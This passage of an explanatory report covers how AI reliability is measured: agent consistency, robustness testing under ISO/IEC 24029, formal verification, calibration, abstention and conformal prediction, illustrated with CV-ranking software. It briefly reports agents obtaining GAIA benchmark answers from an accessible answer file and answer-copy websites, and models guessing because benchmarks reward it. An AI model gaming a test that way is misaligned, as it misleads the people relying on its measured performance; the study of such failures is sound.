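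| | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Time and cost vary little | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when someone rewords the instruction | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
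| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | The violations that occur are minor | 0.39–0.88 |

These figures replace those of an earlier preprint, whose formula for outcome consistency overestimated the variance so much that any task scored zero unless all its runs had the same result. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency in February 2026, calculated with the old formula. Princeton also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA. The correct answer was in a file the agent could access, the names of other files revealed which benchmark was being run, and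 in many cases an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The team closed all three routes for the final version.

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. On GAIA, time and cost varied a lot between runs, which makes budgeting difficult. Consistency also depends on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Depending on the model, consistency mostly rose or fell steadily with task difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues had expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones.

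**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. They differed far more in how they handled reworded instructions, which cost several of them a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. This is surprising, since a tool failure seems more serious than a change in wording. The researchers think a misreading does less damage in τ-bench because the agent has few possible actions, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

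**Predictability.** Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are much better calibrated than older ones. Their confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. Benchmark errors also distort these scores, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

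**Safety.** The most recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. The team leaves safety out of the overall score because an average could hide catastrophic damage that an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But the gains look small partly because of how the overall score is calculated. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and the robustness scores compare an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its normal accuracy. An agent that usually fails can therefore still score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves a third of the overall score with little room to rise. Overall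 scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the best agent falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the worst. The findings on individual metrics, such as the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, seem more informative than the overall trend.

The researchers list several limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. The language model that judged safety makes mistakes. Temperature zero removes one source of variation, so products that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest. Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are also uncertain because the reasoning models kept their default settings, which may have made them vary more. The study includes no model released after May 2026.

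They also concede that their metrics do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, which is defined for a stated period and stated conditions. For a general-purpose agent, nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks the agent will face. Both are easier to settle for ranking software, because its provider has to state an intended purpose and can define a failure, for example as leaving a qualified applicant out of the top group.

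### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as Systems A and B do, so it is useful to measure reliability separately from accuracy while models still make mistakes. Separate measurement would be unnecessary for a model that was always right, because it would also be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always stated full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

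The objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%, though. If a system's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same success rate. At 80% accuracy, about the level of the study's most accurate agent, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. At 99% accuracy, it must be at least 0.96. The tracker's results also support the objection, since its six most reliable agents are also its six most accurate.

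How much the rest matters depends on the stakes and the number of cases. Software that scores a million applicants a year would get 10,000 wrong at 99% accuracy and 10 wrong at 99.999%. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%, though they acknowledged in February 2026 that a straight line through the results so far would bring agents to full reliability in three years. Their expectation is a reasonable guess, but they have no data for the upper steps.

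### Model size and length of reasoning

In the Princeton study, smaller models were often as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so, although larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs can differ in more ways, but they did not test this explanation.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Total error equals bias squared plus variance, and the paper defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. With simple pass-or-fail scoring, Systems A and B both have a total error of 0.2. All of A's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. B's average result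 is 0.8 where it should be 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.04 and leaves a variance of 0.16. Its incoherence is therefore 0.16/0.2, or 0.8.

The team took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting tested, incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer on hard questions, so the team also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-usual reasoning varied more than those with shorter reasoning, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

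*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison does not settle the matter. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. Longer reasoning would then be associated with more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The critique does not dispute the correlation, which is already useful to a provider. If the ranking software reasons at unusual length about one CV, that is an easily measured signal to score the CV again or pass it to a recruiter.

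In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

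Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it can rise while variance falls, so this result does not show that bigger models vary more. If a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it from variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, four fifths of it from variance, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 but variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so applicants would be better off with the larger model. On the science and general knowledge questions, the team also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so part of the variance there comes from changed input.

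Much of the debate about the "Hot Mess" paper concerns its claim that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The first objection hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how much a score varies, but the second does because the right remedy depends on the cause.

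Averaging several answers reduces inconsistency whatever its cause, provided the errors differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per science question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. A provider that scores each CV ten times and averages the results would cut the variance to a tenth but use ten times as much computation. The method is of little use for an agent that takes actions such as paying refunds, because it can't carry out an action ten times and average the results.

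### When identical outputs matter

Identical outputs are most useful when someone has to investigate a result. If a rejected applicant complains, a stored record shows her score. But to find out whether her career break lowered it, the provider has to remove the break from the CV and run the software again. Two runs are enough if the system is deterministic, but if scores also vary by chance, the provider needs many runs of each version to separate the effect of the break from random variation. Identical outputs help engineers find faults in the same way.

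In other work, variation is harmless or even welcome. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They would also require much more reliability from systems whose output takes effect directly than from systems that assist a person who checks the output. Ranking software should meet the stricter standard for applicants outside the top 20 if the recruiter reads only the top 20 files, because the recruiter makes the final choice without checking the software's output for the rest.

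Determinism also does not make a close decision less arbitrary. After the provider installs batch-invariant kernels, the applicant who came 18th on one run and 27th on the next might come 27th every time. Her place would still depend on rounding, and she would lose the chance of ranking higher on another run. If several employers use the same software for similar jobs, she may miss the cut at all of them. For applicants near the cut, it would be fairer to average several runs and have a recruiter read every file within the remaining margin of error.

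Above all, a consistent system can be wrong every time. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, this 2024 model solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks, yet its outcome consistency was 0.76 because it failed most tasks repeatedly. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The ranking software that skips the second column of a CV would do very well on a consistency test, since it gives the applicant the same undeserved low score on every run.

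## Robustness when inputs and conditions change

To find out that the ranking software skips the second column of a CV, the provider has to change the layout, keep the content and compare the scores. The ISO/IEC 24029 series explains how to organise such tests for neural networks, the type of model behind most of today's AI. It has three parts:

- **Part 1**, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), surveys the available methods.
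- **Part 2**, a standard by ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a certain property.
- **Part 3** covers statistical methods, which measure behaviour on test data. The public draft dates from December 2025. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it in April 2026 but have not yet published it as a standard.

### The procedure in Part 3

The draft follows an AI system from its first specification to its retirement. For the ranking software, the main steps would be:

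1. **Describe the domain of use**, meaning the inputs that the system has to handle. These might be CVs in German or English for office jobs, up to five pages long, in PDF or Word format.
2. **List the expected perturbations**, which are changes or disturbances to the input. Developers begin with the domain and go through language, layout and file type, then add further perturbations as failures come to light. They document how strong each one can get.
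3. **Set a threshold for each perturbation** and justify it in writing.
4. **Measure the effect** of each perturbation separately, then of meaningful combinations. Scans might cost the software two percentage points of accuracy and typing errors one, but typing errors in a scan could cost eight.
5. **Measure again on the final hardware**, because lower numerical precision or a different order of calculation can change the results.
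6. **Repeat the tests in operation** on fresh data with the same thresholds, and do so more often where the risk is higher.

The draft distinguishes two kinds of robustness. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult inputs within the domain of use, while out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs from outside it, or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and English loanwords test its in-domain robustness, and Austrian German tests its out-of-domain robustness. Testing on Austrian speakers does not commit the developer to serving them, but users can learn from the results what to expect if they use the recogniser for Austrian German.

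The boundary of the domain depends on the developer's own description. If the provider of the ranking software limits the domain to single-column CVs, the fault with the second column becomes an out-of-domain problem, even though employers will still receive two-column CVs. An auditor should therefore compare the stated domain with the files applicants send.

Testers measure robustness in two main ways. A performance-drop test compares accuracy on normal and changed inputs, so the tester has to know the right answers. In a targeted test, the tester changes one thing in each input, states what should happen to the output, and counts the failures. Under CheckList, a method for testing language software, testers swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address to a text and check that the output stays the same. They can also specify which way the output may move. With the ranking software,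 for example, an additional relevant qualification should never lower the score.

Like outcome consistency, targeted tests can be run without knowing the true ranking, but they also reveal little about the quality of the scores. For example, software that gave every applicant 50 points would pass every test that checks for unchanged output.

### Who sets the thresholds

The draft does not specify how large a drop in performance is acceptable. As under Article 9 of the AI Act, users set each threshold themselves before the assessment. Under the draft, they base it on the task, the context and good practice. If the measured drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust", no matter how large a drop the threshold allows.

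A provider that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, after a baseline evaluation of the system's performance. This is practical because nobody knows at the start what the model can achieve. However, the provider can also choose a threshold that the model already meets, so an auditor still has to judge whether the threshold is strict enough.

### A test plan for the ranking software

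Suppose the provider has data from ten past hiring rounds. Each round had 400 applicants, 20 of them qualified, and 20 places in the top group. On ordinary files, the software puts 180 of the 200 qualified applicants (90%) in the top group. The thresholds and results below are invented.

| Change | Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded CVs (in-domain) | A language model rewords the CVs, and recruiters check a sample for altered facts | At most 10 of the 200 top-group places change hands | 7: pass |
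| Scanned CVs (in-domain) | The provider prints and scans the same CVs | At least 176 qualified applicants found | 178: pass |
| Two-column CVs (in-domain) | The provider puts the same text into two columns | At least 176 found | 150: fail |
| Reworded and scanned CVs (in-domain) | Both changes together | At least 174 found | 168: fail |
| New job category (out-of-domain) | Recruiters assess applications for nursing posts, and the software ranks them | At least 85% of qualified applicants found, or at least 95% of the applications passed to a recruiter | 71% found, 97% passed on: pass |

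The provider can justify the limit of 176 by its consequences. It allows 4 more qualified applicants to be lost over ten rounds, or one every two and a half rounds. Critics may find that too many, but the stated figure gives them something specific to challenge.

For the rewording test, the provider also needs to run the original CVs again as a control. If 4 places go to different candidates in that rerun, rewording accounts for only about 3 of the 7 changes. Rewording should be tested separately because, in the Princeton study, it reduced several agents' accuracy much more than failing tools did.

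Each format also needs its own test. A two-column layout lowers the share of qualified applicants the system finds from 90% to 75%, but if only one CV in 20 has this layout, the overall share falls by less than one percentage point. The nursing result shows that a system can pass an out-of-domain test without ranking unfamiliar applications well, as long as it detects them and leaves them to a person.

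### Average case and worst case

The rewording test estimates what happens to ordinary applicants, who do not choose their words to exploit the software. An applicant who does can try many versions to find the most favourable one. If each version has a 1 in 100 chance of lifting an unqualified applicant into the top group, and the effects are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI, has been at the enquiry stage since May 2026.

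Testers can search for the worst case, but finding no failures is only weak evidence that none exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a contest among 13 tools for checking neural networks. One set of 60 problems included failures that its designers had made hard to find. The most successful tool found 45 of these failures, while a simple baseline tool with a standard attack method found none.

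### Proofs of robustness

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss. In Part 2, ISO/IEC describe a process in which the developer expresses the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the task as showing that, for a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, Φ(x) lies outside S for every x in X.

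In a tiny example network, the input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One internal unit computes a = max(0, x − 0.5), another computes b = max(0, 0.5 − x), and the output is a + b. The developer wants to prove that the output stays below 0.15. Each unit is at most 0.1, but this only proves that the output is at most 0.2. That bound is too loose because a and b are never positive at the same time. If the developer splits the input range at 0.5, a is zero in the lower half and b is zero in the upper half, so the output is at most 0.1 in both, which completes the proof.

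The best tools in the 2026 competition also calculate bounds and split cases, but they use tighter bounds and run on graphics chips. The number of possible cases can still double with each additional unit. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Tools for large networks therefore usually gain speed by allowing some inconclusive results.

| Network | Parameters | Result in 2026 |
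|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | The winning tool proved all 18 properties |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The winning tool proved 123 of 200 properties |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The winning tool proved 418 of 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is a large network, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are much harder to verify, so the transformer benchmark uses very small ones. One tool reported proofs for all 200 properties in that benchmark, but the benchmark contains few cases that would expose a false proof, and the tool gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, so an auditor who receives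 a proof should ask which tool produced it.

Proofs also take time and are easier for networks trained with verification in mind. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six such image classifiers. 2,994 of the checks had no result after 1,000 seconds each. One classifier sorted 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verification tool also proved that the answer stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

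Most such proofs are local, covering only small changes to one sample input, so they do not extend to the next applicant's CV. A global proof covers all possible inputs and is easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning. If the last stage of the ranking software calculates the score from a dozen numbers, the provider might prove that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers the score. The competition included similar requirements for networks in database and video-streaming software, and the winning tool proved all 194 properties in that set. Global proofs seem the most promising use of formal verification in hiring software, although they would not detect an error in reading the years of experience from the CV.

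### Guarantees for larger networks

One way to guarantee robustness in larger networks is to limit how much the output can change when the input changes. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose the network accepts an image x when the output f(x) is positive and rejects it otherwise. The decision then cannot change if the input changes by less than |f(x)|/K. With an output of 0.3 and K = 1, this limit is 0.3.

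Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.005. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers with one to two billion parameters that keep the constant at 1 throughout. They leave out attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate different parts of the input, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. A provider therefore cannot apply the same guarantee to an existing language model.

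Randomised smoothing works with any type of network. The provider adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this vote. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, gives a formula for the certified radius, the distance within which the vote cannot change. If p is the probability of the leading answer on a noisy copy, and all other answers together have probability 1 − p, the formula simplifies to

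R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 permits a change of about 0.003 in every value, or a change of any size in a single value.

The provider has to estimate p from samples and use a cautious lower limit. To establish p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, it needs at least 688 noisy copies, all classified the same way. With 10,000 such copies, the radius rises only to about 1.6. Adding more noise also increases σ, but it makes the inputs harder to classify, which tends to lower p. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), the method is the leading approach to certification because it scales to large networks. The paper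 extends it to models that generate text from images.

### Why text is harder

Brightening a photograph slightly doesn't change what it shows, but text has no comparable measure of a small change. "Managed a team of ten" and "Led ten people" mean nearly the same but share few words, and adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings before processing them, and most guarantees concern distances between these embeddings. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) criticises Lipschitz bounds for depending on such distances when the task concerns strings of words. A small certified radius around a CV's embeddings might contain no other real text.

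Checking every rewording is also impractical. If each word in a 20-word sentence has three synonyms, the sentence has 4²⁰ versions, or more than a trillion, without counting changes in word order.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show a possible compromise. Researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into embeddings and drew the smallest box around the results. The tools then checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers only the rewordings that fall inside the box, and it does not check the embeddings themselves. A counterexample is hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the 662 refuted properties are not a count of misread sentences.

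Work on certifying language models has got as far as GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in GPT-2's first two layers on five samples. This is far from a guarantee about the model's answer, so for free text such as CVs, a provider has to rely mainly on statistical tests.

### Limiting the damage from errors

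Since some errors will remain, the provider also has to limit their consequences. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC accept organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, for example handing control to an operator under certain conditions. The tester then has to check whether the system recognises those conditions.

**Input checks** stop unsuitable files before the model scores them. For example, the software could compare the extracted text with the printed area of the page and hold back a CV if half the text is missing. Such checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the software cannot handle 20 of 400 applications, and a check catches 18 of them but wrongly stops 5% of the other 380. The recruiter then has 37 files to read, 19 of them needlessly, and the model still scores 2 files that should have been stopped.

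**Redundancy** means having a second component do the same job. If two text-extraction programs each fail on 2% of CVs, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.04%. But both may fail on the same layouts. If half of each program's failures occur on the same files, both fail on 1%, which is 25 times as many. Comparing their results does not reveal the error when both skip the same column.

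**A simpler fallback** could use fixed rules to award points for the qualifications and experience applicants enter in the form. It would probably rank people less well, but the provider could check every rule, and the layout of the CV would not affect the score.

**Hand-over to a person** works only if that person has time to review the cases. A recruiter who planned to read 20 files may not get through another 37. The provider can test this in a trial round by adding CVs the system cannot read and counting how many the recruiter opens.

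### Drift and feedback loops

The ranking software can become less accurate after release even if nobody changes it. Suppose it handles 95% of text files correctly and 80% of scans. If the share of scans rises from 10% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 87.5%. The provider can detect this shift by monitoring the incoming files. A change in the right answer is harder to detect because the applications look the same. If employers no longer value a certain certificate, for instance, the provider could discover this only through new assessments by recruiters.

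The draft of Part 3 requires regular tests on data that represent current use. If a model keeps learning, its developers must test each update on both new and earlier data. Otherwise, an update could improve results for this year's applicants but worsen results for applicants like last year's.

Representative data are hard to get in hiring because the feedback loop that Article 15 addresses affects monitoring as well as training. Software that ranks almost everyone who has changed careers too low may appear to work very well if the provider checks only how its top-ranked applicants perform.

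A random sample of low-ranked applicants can correct this. Suppose recruiters read 10 of the 380 low-ranked files in each of 50 rounds, 500 files in all. If the software still finds 18 of every 20 qualified applicants, it misses two per round, and the recruiters should find about 3 qualified people. If they find 15, the software is missing about 11 per round. If the employer also interviews the qualified people from the sample, it can train later versions of the model on applicants whom the software would have turned away.

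## Predicting when a system will fail

A random sample of low-ranked files shows roughly how many qualified applicants the ranking software misses, but not which ones. The software can help a recruiter decide which scores to check by attaching a confidence level to each score, provided that confidence is lower where the score is wrong. People can also predict failures from the task itself. For example, if the software skips the second column of a file without any drop in confidence, a recruiter who knows about the fault can still predict every case.

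### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate calibration with weather forecasts: if a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps:

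ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and confidence that carries no information gives 0.5.

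The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better, although the Princeton tracker reverses the scale. Two more imaginary systems, each with 80 right answers out of 100, show how the measures differ:

| | System C | System D |
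|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on every answer | 95% on 80 answers, 20% on the other 20 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers | About 4 (all answers tie) | 16 |

Each of System C's 80 right answers adds 0.04 to the total and each of its 20 wrong answers adds 0.64, so its Brier score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.16. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which answers to check because every answer gets the same score, 0.8.

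A provider can often repair poor calibration after training. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead. Relabelling would not help System C, because all its answers have the same stated confidence. An auditor who receives only a calibration figure should therefore ask for the AUROC too.

### How well language models rate their own answers

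The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to ask it for one. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task and then had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things such as the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Stated confidence was generally too high. Effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, and the best rating had an AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher. This comparison uses whichever rating was best for each model, so a provider choosing one in advance should expect a smaller gain. Averaging all the ratings predicted failure less well than confidence alone.

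Effort was most informative on tasks that require reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that require recall. The provider of the ranking software could test whether asking how hard it was to work out an applicant's career history identifies more errors than asking about confidence.

A model's own uncertainty may not reveal some of its errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models with a stronger one, token by token. After a model made something up, its uncertainty about the next token fell back within one token, but the raised risk of error lasted up to 23 times longer. Semantic entropy, a common warning method, gave about 30% fewer alarms in these confident stretches, although they contained nearly four times as many fabrications. The problem grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Among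 the Princeton agents, better calibration did not always bring better discrimination.

### Abstention and the reward for guessing

A system abstains when it gives no answer and leaves the case to someone else. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. If System D answers only where its confidence is 95%, its coverage falls from 100% to 80% and the error rate among its answers falls from 20% to 5%. Abstaining does not lower System C's error rate, because any answers it withholds are as likely to be right as the rest.

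How often a system should abstain depends on how harmful its errors are. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the system should answer when p exceeds 75%, and with a penalty of 9 points, when p exceeds 90%.

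Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gives some. They argue that developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests end up with models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a student who leaves a question blank gets no points for it.

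Models also guess because of their earlier training, in which they learn to predict text but cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The ranking software could similarly misjudge the worth of a foreign diploma that appears only once in the training data.

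The researchers propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 would therefore have dropped on an ordinary leaderboard despite making far fewer errors. When the questions stated how errors would count, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models.

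Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour safer models, but whether developers would produce them if leaderboards adopted the rule remains untested. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

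Another approach is to reward calibration during training. This can be done with the Brier score, where lower is better, because a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16 and stating 100% gives 0.20. But a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% would have a perfect Brier score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem with RLCR, a method whose reward combines correctness with the Brier score. In one run on competition mathematics, the Brier score generally improved throughout training, while accuracy peaked early and then declined. A provider that trains for calibration should therefore track accuracy separately.

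### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, describes the procedure. Suppose the ranking software labels applicants "qualified" or "not qualified", and the provider wants the set to miss the right label at most 10% of the time:

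1. **Collect calibration cases.** Recruiters label 999 applications that the provider did not use for training.
2. **Score each case.** The score is high when the model was badly wrong. Here it is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recruiters' label, so a probability of 85% gives a score of 0.15.
3. **Find the cut-off.** The provider sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose this score is 0.7.
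4. **Build a set for each new applicant.** The set includes every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with an 85% chance of being qualified gets the single label "qualified". One with a 55% chance gets both labels, so a recruiter should read the file.

The method works because the new applicant's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 900 of them it does not exceed the cut-off. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the set for input X, Y is the right answer and α is the accepted error rate. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will give both labels to nearly everyone.

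The method does require the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Hiring can easily break this condition. If recruiters have labelled only applicants whom the software ranked highly, the calibration cases differ systematically from the people who apply. A change in the job market has a similar effect. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) shows that weighted versions of the method can restore the guarantee in principle. In practice, the weights are difficult to compute because the provider needs to know how the new applicants differ from the old ones.

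Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over all applicants. Suppose one applicant in ten has a career break. If the sets contain the right label for 92% of the others and only 72% of those with a break, the average is still 90%. The provider can get a guarantee for each group by running the procedure separately on each, if it has enough labelled cases. It cannot get one for every individual this way because, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), nobody can guarantee coverage for each possible input without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

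The average includes applicants who get both labels, and for them the set is always right. If 400 of 1,000 applicants get both labels, all 100 permitted errors fall among the other 600. The error rate for those 600, who get a single label and whose cases the software decides alone, is then almost 17%. An employer who reads "90% guaranteed" in the instructions would probably expect a lower error rate in these cases.

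### Whether easy tasks are safe

People who have no confidence level to go by often assume that a system that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this assumption failed for language models. Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, got better at hard tasks but did not become reliable on easy ones.

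Later models have improved, but unevenly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires success across ten closely related prompts. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models abstain from answering questions about things that do not exist. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model made up answers much more often. Specialist training helped a medical version of Gemma 3, but specialist versions of Mistral did worse than the original.

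Training a model for a different purpose can also affect its error rate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to sound warmer made wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more likely on average. A provider that gives its software a friendlier tone should therefore repeat its accuracy tests, because what recruiters have learned about the old version may no longer hold.

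### Forecasting success on a single task

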